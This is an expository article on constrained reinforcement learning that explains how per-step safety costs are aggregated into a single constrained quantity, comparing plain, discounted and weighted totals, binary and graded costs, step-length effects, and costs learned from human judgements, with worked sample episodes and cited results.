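# How to add up safety costs over time in constrained reinforcement learning

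## Cost constraints and four sample episodes

In constrained reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can while keeping a separate measure of its unsafe behaviour under a limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists robotics, autonomous driving and healthcare as promising fields for it, along with a newer one, the fine-tuning of language models. In all of these fields, unsafe behaviour happens at particular moments. A robot might hit an obstacle, drive safely for a while, then hit another. Because the limit applies to a single number, someone has to choose a rule for combining these moments into one number. This rule is the *aggregation*, and a policy that passes under one reasonable rule can fail under another.

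*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduced Safety Gym, a suite of simulated environments. In one, a small robot has to reach a series of goal positions without driving into circular danger zones. At each step the *agent*, the program that controls the robot, receives the *state*, a description of the situation that includes the robot's speed, the direction of the goal and the distances to nearby zones. It then picks an *action*, in this case how much to turn and how hard to drive. A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and training changes the policy. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end, which comes after 1,000 steps in the Safety Gym experiments. After each action the environment returns a *reward*, a number that is higher when the robot moves towards its goal.

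The goal of training is to find a policy with a high expected sum of rewards. This sum is often discounted, which means the reward at step $t$ is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number below 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now.

A Markov decision process is the mathematical model of this loop, on the assumption that the current state and action alone fix the probabilities of the next state. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) adds a second number at every step, the *cost*, which is zero when the step is safe, and a *limit* $d$ on the aggregated cost. The problem is then

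$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected sum of rewards under policy $\pi$ and $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected aggregated cost. A designer can also use several costs, each with its own limit.

The formula doesn't specify how to compute $J_c$. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) defines it as the discounted total cost over an endless run. Ray and colleagues use the undiscounted total over a finite episode. Both teams describe their work as constrained reinforcement learning on CMDPs. Wachi and colleagues count seven common formulations of the constraint.

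### Why the cost stays out of the reward

A designer could skip the second number and subtract a fixed penalty from the reward at every unsafe step. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that announced the software, illustrates the problem with this approach using a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fare is high enough, reckless driving is profitable even after the fines. With a constraint, the designer instead sets an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

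Nobody can work out the right penalty coefficient from the safety requirement in advance. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred cost for leaving a safe region smaller than that circle. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the policies collected reward but incurred massive costs, while with a coefficient of 5 they kept costs down but never learned to earn any reward. A workable value may lie between these, but testing each guess takes a full training run. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) report in *Position* that, in a related problem, it took seven runs to find a penalty that brought a neural network within one percentage point of a required 50% sparsity.

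More searching for a penalty coefficient does not always help, as a small example from Ramirez and colleagues shows. Choose $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ to minimise $\cos x$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below 0.5. The answer is 30 degrees, where $\sin x$ is exactly 0.5. Now replace the limit with a penalty and minimise $\cos x + c \sin x$. The minimum is at 90 degrees for any $c$ below 1, where $\sin x$ is twice the limit, and at 0 degrees for any $c$ above 1, where $\sin x$ is 0 but $\cos x$ is at its largest. No value of $c$ gives 30 degrees, because the penalised curve bulges upwards and has its low points only at the ends. Training a neural network is far more complicated, but it is also non-convex, so the designer cannot be sure that a suitable fixed coefficient exists.

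One refinement is an older method that penalises only the excess over the limit. Ramirez and colleagues exempt it from their criticism, but *CSPO* (2026) points out that smooth penalties of this kind typically match the constrained problem only as the coefficient goes to infinity, and that large coefficients can make gradients noisier and policies too cautious.

A cost limit also improves accountability, because anyone can check whether a policy stays within a limit of 25. A coefficient of 0.7 doesn't set a maximum cost. Lowering it to 0.6 relaxes the safety requirement, but as Ramirez and colleagues put it, the change can pass for hyperparameter tuning.

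Constraints are not always the right tool. Ramirez and colleagues grant that penalties may suit soft preferences better and that constrained problems can be hard to solve. Ray and colleagues address a more fundamental objection, that a designer who can write a wrong reward can also write a wrong cost, so separating the two only moves the problem. They conjecture in reply that a rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product may be useless for the next. The objection still mostly applies to aggregation, because a limit on the wrong summary of the costs is a wrong constraint even if training enforces it exactly.

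### A penalty that moves

The usual way to solve the constrained problem brings the penalty back, but lets it change during training. Write the problem as a single expression, the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda \, \big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The number $\lambda$ is the *Lagrange multiplier*. Training looks for the policy that makes $L$ large and the multiplier that makes it small. Hold $\lambda$ still for a moment. The term $\lambda d$ is then the same for every policy, and what remains is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each step pays $r - \lambda c$ instead of $r$. So the algorithm improves the policy on that penalised reward, measures the cost of the new policy, and corrects the multiplier:

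$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big),$$

with a small step size $\alpha$. Then it repeats.

In an invented example, the limit is 25 per episode, $\alpha = 0.01$ and the current multiplier is 0.50. The latest batch of episodes has an average total cost of 45, which is 20 over the limit, so the multiplier rises by 0.20 to 0.70. Suppose the robot can cut through a danger zone for 0.6 extra reward at a cost of 1. Before the update, this shortcut added $0.6 - 0.5 = 0.1$ to the penalised reward. After it, the shortcut subtracts 0.1, so the penalised reward no longer favours it. Further training removes many such shortcuts, and the next batch averages 20. That is 5 under the limit, so the multiplier falls by 0.05 to 0.65. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes the multiplier as the price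 of violating the constraint. A fixed penalty is the special case $\alpha = 0$, where the multiplier stays constant.

The designer still has to choose $\alpha$, and a poor choice affects how well training solves the problem, but it doesn't change the problem itself as a poor fixed coefficient does. The plain update doesn't guarantee good behaviour during training, because the multiplier can overshoot and oscillate, as Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) describe in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*.

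A designer can turn $J_c$ into a penalty on each step because reward and cost are both sums over the steps, with the same weights. Wachi and colleagues give this similarity to the reward as a reason the expected cumulative cost is such a popular constraint. An aggregation that is not a sum does not split up in this way, so a designer who wants to use one has to derive a training signal from it by another method.

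### Where the framework came from

Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) studied a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput in a queue, and treated discounted, total and average costs in separate chapters. For problems with finitely many states and actions, Kushwaha and colleagues credit Altman with showing that some optimal policy is stationary, meaning that it uses the same rule at every time step, though it may have to randomise. For example, if the limit is 25 per episode, a cautious policy that costs 10 leaves part of the limit unused and a bold one that costs 40 exceeds it, but choosing between them with a fair coin costs 25 on average. When the designer knows the transition probabilities and the problem is small, linear programming finds the optimal policy directly. The variables are the discounted frequencies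 of each state-action pair under the policy, and both reward and cost are linear in them.

That method cannot handle robots with continuous movements and neural-network policies. For these, Achiam and colleagues proposed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) in 2017, presenting it as the first general-purpose policy search method guaranteed to nearly satisfy the constraint at every update. At each update, CPO estimates from the current policy how reward and cost would change, keeps the new policy close to the current one, and computes a new multiplier instead of carrying over the previous one. In the 2017 experiments, CPO held the cost close to the limit, while a method with a running multiplier often corrected too much or too little.

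Ray and colleagues later found the reverse. They scaled violations so that PPO, a standard algorithm with no constraint, scored 1. Averaged over 18 environments, CPO scored 0.593, and two methods with running multipliers scored 0.026 and 0.018. CPO kept far more of the reward, as expected of a method that was not enforcing the limit. The comparison is not a clean replication, because Ray and colleagues left out a learned predictor of failures that the 2017 team had used to tighten the constraint, tuned each class of algorithm by hand, and ran three random seeds per environment. Still, the gap is large. Methods with running multipliers became common baselines, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Safety Gym and the later Safety-Gymnasium with popularising the version built on PPO.

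### Four episodes with the same total

Ray and colleagues set the cost limit at 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, an average of 0.025 per step. Each of four made-up cost records, with steps numbered from 0 to 999, adds up to exactly 25.

| Episode | Steps with a cost | Cost at each of them | Total | Average per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 39, 79, 119, … 999 | 1 | 25 | 0.025 |
| Early run | 0 to 24 | 1 | 25 | 0.025 |
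| Late run | 975 to 999 | 1 | 25 | 0.025 |
| Single severe step | 500 | 25 | 25 | 0.025 |

The first three episodes each have 25 unsafe steps of cost 1. In the scattered episode, 39 safe steps come before each unsafe one. The fourth episode has a single unsafe step of cost 25. It could not occur in the Safety Gym benchmark, where each step has a cost of either 0 or 1, so it assumes that the cost increases with the severity of the violation.

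A constraint on the plain total does not distinguish between the four episodes, whereas a discounted total would, because it gives later steps less weight. If every episode of a policy matched any one of these records, the policy would meet the limit exactly and the multiplier would not change. The penalty is also the same for all four. At a multiplier of 0.70, it subtracts $25 \times 0.70 = 17.5$ from each episode's reward, so if the late run earns one unit more reward than the scattered episode, it also scores one unit higher on the penalised objective.

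Which of the four episodes a designer would accept depends on what happened in them. Suppose the robot works in a warehouse. The scattered episode might be 25 brief, light brushes against shelving. In the early run, somebody might have switched the robot on inside a danger zone, and it needed 25 steps to drive out, which may not be the policy's fault. In the late run, the robot has entered a zone and is still there when the record stops, so nobody knows how long it would have stayed. The single severe step might be one hard collision. A designer who worries about scratched paint might accept the collision but object to the brushes, while one with people on the warehouse floor would rule out the collision whatever the total.

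## What to record at each step

A designer has to decide what harm the cost stands for before choosing how to add it up. In the four sample episodes, a cost of 1 could mean a litre of fuel, a scratched shelf or a dropped glass, and timing affects each differently.

### Five kinds of harm

Some quantities add up to the same total in any order. A vehicle that has burned 25 litres of fuel has 25 litres less in the tank, whenever it burned them. A worker who absorbs a poison that the body doesn't clear carries the same dose whether it came in one morning or over a month. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) describes such costs as a transferable budget, meaning that the agent can use at one step what it saved at another. The designer needs to know the amount at each step and the period over which amounts add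 up, but not their order. But if the body slowly clears the poison, the spacing of the exposures matters too. Ray and colleagues observe that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost doesn't make the system usefully safer. A tolerable dose is an example.

A collision is different because nobody can undo it. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that may release a glass only over a stable surface, because letting go anywhere else is an irreversible failure. The important facts to record are whether the failure happened and when it first happened, since the damage remains at every later step. The designer also has to know whether consecutive unsafe steps are separate events. The 25 unsafe steps in the early run could be 25 accidents or one accident recorded 25 times.

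Machines also have operating limits that apply at every moment, such as the torque a joint can bear. Milosevic and colleagues trained simulated humanoids to walk under several limits of this kind, including a cap of 1.3 times body weight on the force between foot and ground. A single footfall that exceeds the cap violates the limit, however gentle the others are. The designer therefore needs the value at each moment, including any peak between two recordings, and can ignore earlier values.

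Overheating, by contrast, depends on earlier steps. Suppose a motor warms by 4 degrees at each overloaded step, cools by 1 degree at each normal step until it is back at its starting temperature, and fails at 60 degrees above that. In the early run, it fails at the fifteenth overloaded step. In the scattered episode, it never gets more than 4 degrees above its starting temperature, because 39 normal steps separate the overloads. So the designer needs to record the length of each unsafe run and of each gap between runs. With a temperature sensor, the designer could simply record the temperature and treat it as an operating limit.

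Some processes have no end, like a production line that runs day and night and is allowed a small share of faulty parts. The designer then has to limit a rate instead of a final total, and say over what period the rate must hold. A limit of 1% over a year would allow more than three consecutive days of nothing but faulty parts. It also matters whether the rate is per hour or per part, because a line that slows down makes fewer faulty parts per hour even if the share of faulty parts stays the same.

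### Binary and graded costs

A *binary* cost is 1 if the step is unsafe and 0 otherwise, while a *graded* cost increases with severity. Safety Gym's costs are binary by default. It returns one cost for each kind of unsafe object and a combined cost, which is either their sum or a flag that is 1 if any of them is nonzero. A robot that hits a vase while inside a danger zone therefore has a combined cost of 2 under the sum and 1 under the flag. Ray and colleagues used the flag in their experiments.

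The main argument for binary costs is that people can understand the limit before training starts. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, who were designing behaviour for video game characters, show why. If $c_t$ is always 0 or 1, its expected value is the probability that step $t$ is unsafe, so the expected discounted total is

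$$J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t c_t\right] = Z \cdot \Pr(\text{unsafe}), \qquad Z = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t,$$

where the probability is for a step drawn at random with weights proportional to $\gamma^t$. Dividing the limit by $Z$ turns it into a probability. Roy and colleagues could then simply require a character to stay off forbidden terrain 99% of the time. In practice they weighted all steps equally, which makes the limit a plain share of steps. They contrast this with an earlier project that used other costs, where the researchers first had to train an agent without constraints to find out what range of costs was typical.

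A binary cost omits severity, so brushing a shelf and ramming it both count as 1. A graded cost can separate them. It can also fall as the robot's behaviour improves, even before the robot is completely safe, which could help training. *AutoCost* (2023) reports that two constrained methods with binary costs met a limit of 0.5 in Safety Gym but failed to reach zero violations when the limit was zero. It proposes adding a second cost, found by automated search. Binary costs may have caused the failure by giving too little guidance near zero, though the training algorithms may also have contributed.

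The difficulty with a graded cost is that its scale determines how many mild violations equal one severe violation. Suppose a robot can brush a shelf at 0.2 metres per second or hit it at 1 metre per second, and each contact lasts one step. The designer could record the speed or its square, which is proportional to the energy of the impact. In the table, a brush has a cost of 1 on both scales.

| What the cost measures | Brush | Collision | Collisions allowed by a total limit of 25 |
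|---|---|---|---|
| Contact (binary) | 1 | 1 | 25 |
| Speed | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Square of speed | 1 | 25 | 1 |

All three are reasonable things to record, but the number of collisions they permit ranges from 1 to 25. Multiplying every cost and the limit by the same constant would change nothing, because only the ratio between the cost of a brush and the cost of a collision matters. The binary cost also sets this ratio, at one to one. A designer who picks a unit because the simulator reports it chooses the ratio without considering it.

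The same problem arises when a cost combines different kinds of harm. Milosevic and colleagues add up violations of limits on speed, force, torque and muscle use before using them in training, so the scaling of each signal determines how much excess torque counts as being as bad as a given excess of force. A designer can avoid some of these comparisons by recording light and hard contacts as separate binary costs, each with its own limit. Each limit is then a rate that someone can check, but the extra cost adds one more multiplier to train.

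### How long a step lasts

A limit such as 25 per episode applies to a total over steps, but harm usually depends on how many seconds the unsafe behavior lasts. *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) examines what happens when an agent takes 50 actions per second instead of 10. With a binary cost, one second of unsafe contact then adds 50 to the total cost instead of 10, so a limit of 25 allows half a second of contact instead of two and a half seconds. An episode of 1,000 steps also shrinks from 100 seconds to 20, so the permitted share of time is still 2.5%, but the longest single contact allowed is one-fifth as long.

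The remedy is to define the cost per second and multiply it by the step length. If contact costs 1 per second, each step in contact costs 0.1 at 10 steps per second and 0.02 at 50. The total is then the number of seconds in contact, so a limit of 2.5 allows 2.5 seconds of contact at either rate.

A discount factor needs the same care. As a rule of thumb, an agent with discount factor $\gamma$ takes about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps of the future into account, which is 100 steps when $\gamma$ is 0.99. That is 10 seconds at 10 steps per second but only 2 seconds at 50. To keep the horizon at 10 seconds, the designer raises the discount factor to the power of the ratio of the step lengths. When steps are five times shorter, 0.99 becomes

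$$0.99^{1/5} \approx 0.998,$$

which gives a horizon of about 500 steps, or 10 seconds again. Tallec and colleagues derive both conversions from the integral of discounted reward over continuous time, and *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (2021) uses the same one for the discount factor.

*An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the usual formula gives the first reward a weight of 1, although in continuous time that reward arrives at the end of the first step, when its weight has already dropped to $\gamma$. This makes the sum too large by a factor of $1/\gamma$. With a fixed step length, the error is harmless for rewards, because scaling them all equally does not change which policy is best. But a cost total has to stay below a fixed number, so the extra factor tightens the limit, by about 1%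 when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

Scaling costs by step length suits harms that accumulate while a condition lasts, but not single events. If a dropped glass costs 1 at the step where it lands, scaling would make the same accident count one-fifth as much at 50 steps per second as at 10. The designer should record an event once, at full cost, whatever the step length. The designer should not rescale a torque limit either, though shorter steps will catch brief peaks that longer ones miss.

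Some controllers also vary how often they make decisions. In *TARC* (2025), a robot's policy can hold its previous action for several steps, and the constraint limits how often it chooses a new one. If the designer of such a robot recorded danger only at new decisions, the robot could spend a full second in a danger zone while holding one action and incur a cost of only 1. The cost should instead grow with the time spent in danger.

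Short steps are hard to learn from even when the units are consistent. Tallec and colleagues prove that as steps shrink, so does the difference in value between taking one action and another for a single step, until a learned estimate can no longer rank the actions. In their experiments, two standard algorithms that rely on such estimates broke down at short steps. The proof is about rewards, but a *cost critic* learns to estimate the same kind of sum, the future aggregated cost from a given state. If it scores individual actions, it should face the same problem.

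### Tokens, turns and whole replies

A language model has no clock, so the designer has to choose what counts as a step. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the smallest unit, the *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the constraint limits the discounted total of token costs. In a conversation, a step can instead be a *turn*, one complete message from the model. When training uses single exchanges, the whole reply is the only step in the episode, so there is nothing to add up over time, and the limit applies to the average cost over many prompts.

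A limit on total cost penalises wordiness if costs are recorded per token, and repetition if they are recorded per turn. Suppose an assistant gives dangerous instructions that take up 60 tokens of one reply. With a binary cost on every harmful token, the total is 60, and with a binary cost on every harmful turn, it is 1. If the assistant spreads the same 60 tokens over two replies, the token total stays at 60 but the turn total rises to 2. Token costs are also harder to assign, because a sentence can be dangerous even when no single word in it is.

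Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, record a cost at each turn of a dialogue. They trained a customer service agent for food delivery in conversations with simulated customers, who rated their satisfaction at the end. At each turn, the agent produces private reasoning, a message to the customer and a decision. The cost is 1 if the decision is expensive, such as offering compensation, and 0 otherwise. The limit applies to the discounted total over the whole dialogue, and a running multiplier sets the penalty for each expensive decision. Gao and colleagues say that earlier work on safe language models typically limits the cost of individual responses instead. A limit on the whole dialogue lets the agent decide when compensation is worth offering. But because the cost is binary, a small voucher counts the same as a full refund if both are classed as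 expensive.

In other recent work on language-model agents, "cost" means spending rather than harm, so the results are hard to compare with a safety limit. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) minimises the cost of running the agents and places the constraint on their reliability, which it holds at a level the user chooses. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) deals with budgets that can change after training.

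### Costs learned from human judgements

Sometimes nobody can write a formula for the cost, even though people can judge it. A passenger, for example, can tell that one drive felt more dangerous than another. People could label each step as safe or unsafe, but *TraCeS* (2025) notes that such detailed feedback may not be readily available, and instead works out each step's contribution from sparse labels on whole trajectories. A model can also do the labelling. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), a vision–language model scores an image of the scene after each action, so the score describes the state the action led to. The paper also tests whether the score predicts later violations.

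Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, learn a cost for each step from two judgements about whole trajectories: which of two is safer, and whether each is safe at all. They start from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. If $\hat C(\tau)$ is the discounted total of the learned costs along trajectory $\tau$, the probability that a person prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ is

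$$\Pr(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat C(\tau_2) - \hat C(\tau_1))}}.$$

The probability is one half when the totals are equal and about 88% when the total for $\tau_2$ is 2 higher. The limit is fixed at zero, so safe trajectories should have negative totals and unsafe ones positive totals.

Comparisons show which trajectory is worse but give little information about how much worse, and expected cost depends on the size of each cost. In an invented example, the limit on expected cost is 25, nine episodes cost 10 each, and the tenth costs 200, so the average is 29. A learned cost that gives the tenth episode 40 ranks all ten correctly and still marks the tenth as unsafe, but its average is 13, so the policy appears to meet the limit. Li and colleagues argue that this kind of error is common because one violation often leads to others, and a few episodes end up with very high costs,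 which the standard model tends to underestimate.

Their correction is a *dead zone*. Training pushes the total of every unsafe trajectory above a positive number $\delta$ instead of above zero, which stretches the upper end of the scale. In a simulated navigation task with a limit of 20, the standard model led to a policy with a true cost of 27.0, and the corrected model to one with 18.5. A policy trained on the true costs reached 20.7. All three earned similar rewards. RLSF, an earlier method that learns a binary cost, produced a policy that was too cautious, with a cost of 8.2 and about a quarter of the reward. Across six simulated robot tasks, policies trained with the standard model exceeded the limit in five, and those trained with the corrected model in none. Li and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on a small language model, in which an AI judge gave their method a win rate of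 82.1% for harmlessness, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF, an existing method.

These results depend on a suitable $\delta$. The best value tested was 1, while 2 made the policies too cautious. Li and colleagues adjust $\delta$ during training so that the predicted share of unsafe trajectories matches the share that people label unsafe. This accounts for how often violations happen but not how severe they are. They also assume that people's judgements are correct and consistent.

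Comparisons of whole episodes also contain an implicit aggregation, because the person comparing them has already weighed their unsafe moments against each other. A person might judge the late run worse than the scattered episode because the danger lasted so long. The learned cost depends only on the current state and action, so it cannot represent that reason unless the state includes how long the robot has been in danger. Otherwise, the model can only assign higher costs to states that are more common in the episodes people disliked.

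## Totals and discounted totals

Once every step has a cost, the simplest aggregation multiplies each cost by a weight and adds up the results:

$$C = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} w(t)\, c_t,$$

where $N$ is the number of steps in the episode and the weight $w(t)$ sets how much a cost at step $t$ counts. A plain total gives every step a weight of 1. A discounted total uses geometric weights, $w(t) = \gamma^t$. Weights can also rise. Suppose the warehouse is empty when the robot starts its shift and gradually fills with staff, so a late collision is more likely to hurt someone. The designer could then use $w(t) = 2(t+1)/1001$, which climbs in a straight line from almost 0 to almost 2 and averages 1 over 1,000 steps.

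| Episode | Equal weights | Geometric weights, $\gamma = 0.99$ | Rising weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 25 | 2.04 | 26.0 |
| Early run | 25 | 22.2 | 0.65 |
| Late run | 25 | 0.0012 | 49.4 |
| Single severe step | 25 | 0.164 | 25.0 |

With geometric weights, the early run's total safety cost is about 18,000 times that of the equally long late run. With rising weights, the late run's total is 76 times that of the early run. The growing number of staff is a reason to prefer rising weights. The usual reason for using geometric weights is that they make learning easier, which has nothing to do with harm.

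### Why learning favours geometric weights

To improve a policy, an algorithm needs to know how much cost will follow from the current state. With geometric weights, the cost critic $V(s)$ satisfies a Bellman equation, which splits the future into the next step and everything after it:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,c + \gamma V(s')\,\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate of $V(s)$ a little towards $c + \gamma V(s')$, so it can learn from single steps without waiting for the episode to end. The same equation holds at every step because the ratio between one weight and the next is always $\gamma$.

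Most other weights don't have this property. With the rising weights, the ratio $w(t+1)/w(t)$ is 2 after the first step and 1.01 after the hundredth, so the critic needs the time as an input:

$$V(s,t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,c_t + \frac{w(t+1)}{w(t)}\, V(s', t+1)\right].$$

Equal weights are a borderline case. Their ratio is always 1, but if the episode stops at step 1,000, a robot with 900 steps left will usually incur more cost than one in the same position with 10 steps left. The critic can predict different costs for the two robots only if the state includes a clock. No clock is needed if the episode ends with an event the agent observes, such as a completed delivery. In an endless run, the plain total usually grows without bound.

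The discounted total stays finite, because the weights of an endless run add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

This sum is the *effective horizon*, and it explains the earlier rule of thumb. With a discount factor of 0.99, the weights add up to 100, the equivalent of 100 steps at full weight. Costs after step 100 still count, but less and less. The first 100 steps carry 63% of the total weight, the first 300 carry 95%, and the second half of a 1,000-step episode carries less than 1%. For the effective horizon to be as long as that episode, the discount factor must be 0.999.

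### Converting the limit

A discounted total needs a limit on the same scale, as Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, point out. But safety requirements usually take the form of a rate or a plain count, such as at most 25 unsafe steps in 1,000. For binary costs, Roy and colleagues turned a discounted limit into a probability by dividing it by the sum of the weights. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, go the other way and multiply the permitted rate $d_{\text{rate}}$ by that sum:

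$$d = d_{\text{rate}}\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t = d_{\text{rate}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^N}{1-\gamma}.$$

Roy and colleagues' probability already gives early steps more weight. Because a plain rate doesn't, Ma and colleagues have to assume that unsafe steps are equally likely to occur at any point in the episode.

In a long episode, $\gamma^N$ is close to zero, so the discounted limit is roughly the rate times the effective horizon. Ma and colleagues allowed 10% of steps to be unsafe and used a discount factor of 0.99, so their limit was $0.1/0.01 = 10$. With the same discount factor, the Safety Gym limit of 25 in 1,000 steps is a rate of 0.025 and a discounted limit of about 2.5.

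All four sample episodes meet the original limit exactly. Under the converted limit, the early run fails with almost nine times the permitted cost, while the late run passes with a two-thousandth of it. The single severe step also passes. The conversion assumes that costs are spread evenly over time, which isn't true of these three episodes. The scattered episode has evenly spaced violations, but it passes only because its first unsafe step comes after 39 safe ones. If the violations began at step 0, their discounted total would be 3.02 and the episode would fail.

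The two limits can diverge widely in longer runs. In a run of 1,000 steps, a robot that starts inside a danger zone has to leave within two steps to meet the converted limit. But one that first drives safely for 367 steps can spend the remaining 633 in a danger zone and still meet that limit, even though its plain total is 25 times the original limit.

A policy that doesn't observe the time cannot deliberately delay its violations until the end, but the task can still make them happen late. If the only danger zone is on the far side of the warehouse and the robot takes 367 steps to get there, it cannot commit a violation before then.

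In two Safety Gym tasks, 6.4% and 6.1% of the steps taken by Ma and colleagues' method were unsafe, well within the original limit of 10%. However, the method applies the discounted limit to the future cost from every state where a safe policy exists, not just to the cost from the start of the episode. This prevents much of the undercounting of late costs. In the late run, for example, the discounted cost from step 975 onwards is 22.2 if the weights restart from 1 at that step.

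### When discounting suits a safety cost

Discounting is exactly right if a run has the same chance of ending after every step. Suppose a supervisor has a 1% chance of switching the robot off after each step, whatever it is doing. The probability that the robot is still running at step $t$ is $0.99^t$, so its expected plain total is the discounted total with a factor of 0.99. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar reading of a discounted value for reaching a target region safely. A designer who accepts this argument should base the factor on the actual average length of the runs. If robots run for 5,000 steps on average, the factor is 0.9998. A factor of 0.99 would give a robot about a one in 18,000 chance of reaching step 975, so it does not suit a robot that always completes a 1,000-step shift.

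Two further arguments for discounting concern learning. The first is that discounting lowers variance. If the costs at different steps were independent and equally variable, the discounted total with a factor of 0.99 would have about as much variance as 50 undiscounted steps, while the plain total would have the variance of all 1,000. This makes it easier for an algorithm to judge whether an action raised the costs that followed it. It doesn't make it easier to check whether the limit is met. Under the same assumption, the standard deviation of the discounted total, relative to its mean, is more than twice that of the plain total, because the discounted total depends mostly on the first few hundred steps.

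The other argument for discounting is stability. A critic learns from its own estimate for the next state, so errors in that estimate spread to earlier states. With a discount factor of 1, an error doesn't shrink as it spreads. A factor of 0.99 shrinks it by 1% at each step back, so about 5% remains after 300 steps.

A late injury is no less serious than an early one. Discounting such harms makes training easier, but it also changes the safety requirement.

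Discounting does not change the requirement if the limit is zero. Costs are never negative and every weight is positive, so the expected discounted total can be zero only if the agent never incurs a cost. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses this fact to turn a ban on unsafe states into an ordinary discounted constraint. But a violation at step 975 adds only about 0.00006 to the discounted total from the start, so it would be hard to detect from an estimate of that total.

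In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue that a limit on the discounted total can be stricter than the same limit on the plain total. They compare the discounted total of an endless run with the plain total of its first $H$ steps. Discounting reduces the costs before step $H$, but the discounted total also includes costs after it. They argue that the added costs outweigh the reduction when the discount factor is close enough to 1, so keeping the discounted total under a limit also keeps the plain total under it. If costs arrive at a constant rate, the two effects balance when the effective horizon is about $H$, so a factor of 0.99 is far too low for 1,000 steps. The argument also requires costs after step $H$. If the episode ends there, the discounted total can never be higher than the plain total,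 and using the same limit for both always loosens the constraint. Yan and colleagues describe the part of their argument about errors in a learned model as heuristic.

### A test with and without discounting

In *SaFormer*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained policies with a cost discount of 0.99 and again with a discount of 1, which leaves costs undiscounted. The task was to make HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, move fast while limiting the total torque on its joints to extend the life of its motors. They considered the undiscounted version more practical because torque wears out a motor as much in the first step as in the last. All the methods learned offline, from recorded runs.

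SaFormer is a sequence model, the kind of network that language models use. It learns to predict the remaining cost directly from the sums of costs in the recordings. The two methods compared with it, CPQ and BCQ-L, use Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from its own estimate at the next step. The last column shows the Decision Transformer, a sequence model trained without a constraint.

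| Recorded data | Cost discount | Limit | SaFormer | CPQ | BCQ-L | No constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.99 | 400 | 398.9 | 400.8 | 421.7 | 441.9 |
| Medium-replay | 0.99 | 400 | 397.4 | 409.6 | 417.9 | 436.2 |
| Medium-expert | 0.99 | 400 | 395.2 | 393.9 | 425.1 | 429.8 |
| Medium | 1 | 4,490 | 4,487 | 4,548 | 4,530 | 4,532 |
| Medium-replay | 1 | 4,300 | 4,290 | 4,408 | 4,444 | 4,449 |
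| Medium-expert | 1 | 4,300 | 4,297 | 4,370 | 4,469 | 4,479 |

SaFormer met every limit. With a cost discount of 1, both Q-learning methods exceeded every limit by 0.9% to 3.9%. The unconstrained policy exceeded the limits by only 0.9% to 4.2%, so BCQ-L had barely reduced the cost. It closed only 3% to 6% of the gap between the unconstrained policy and the limit, compared with 15% to 51% with a cost discount of 0.99. CPQ also did worse without discounting, and on the medium data its cost was higher than the unconstrained policy's. The undiscounted limits also required smaller cuts from the unconstrained cost, 1% to 4% compared with 7% to 9% for the discounted ones.

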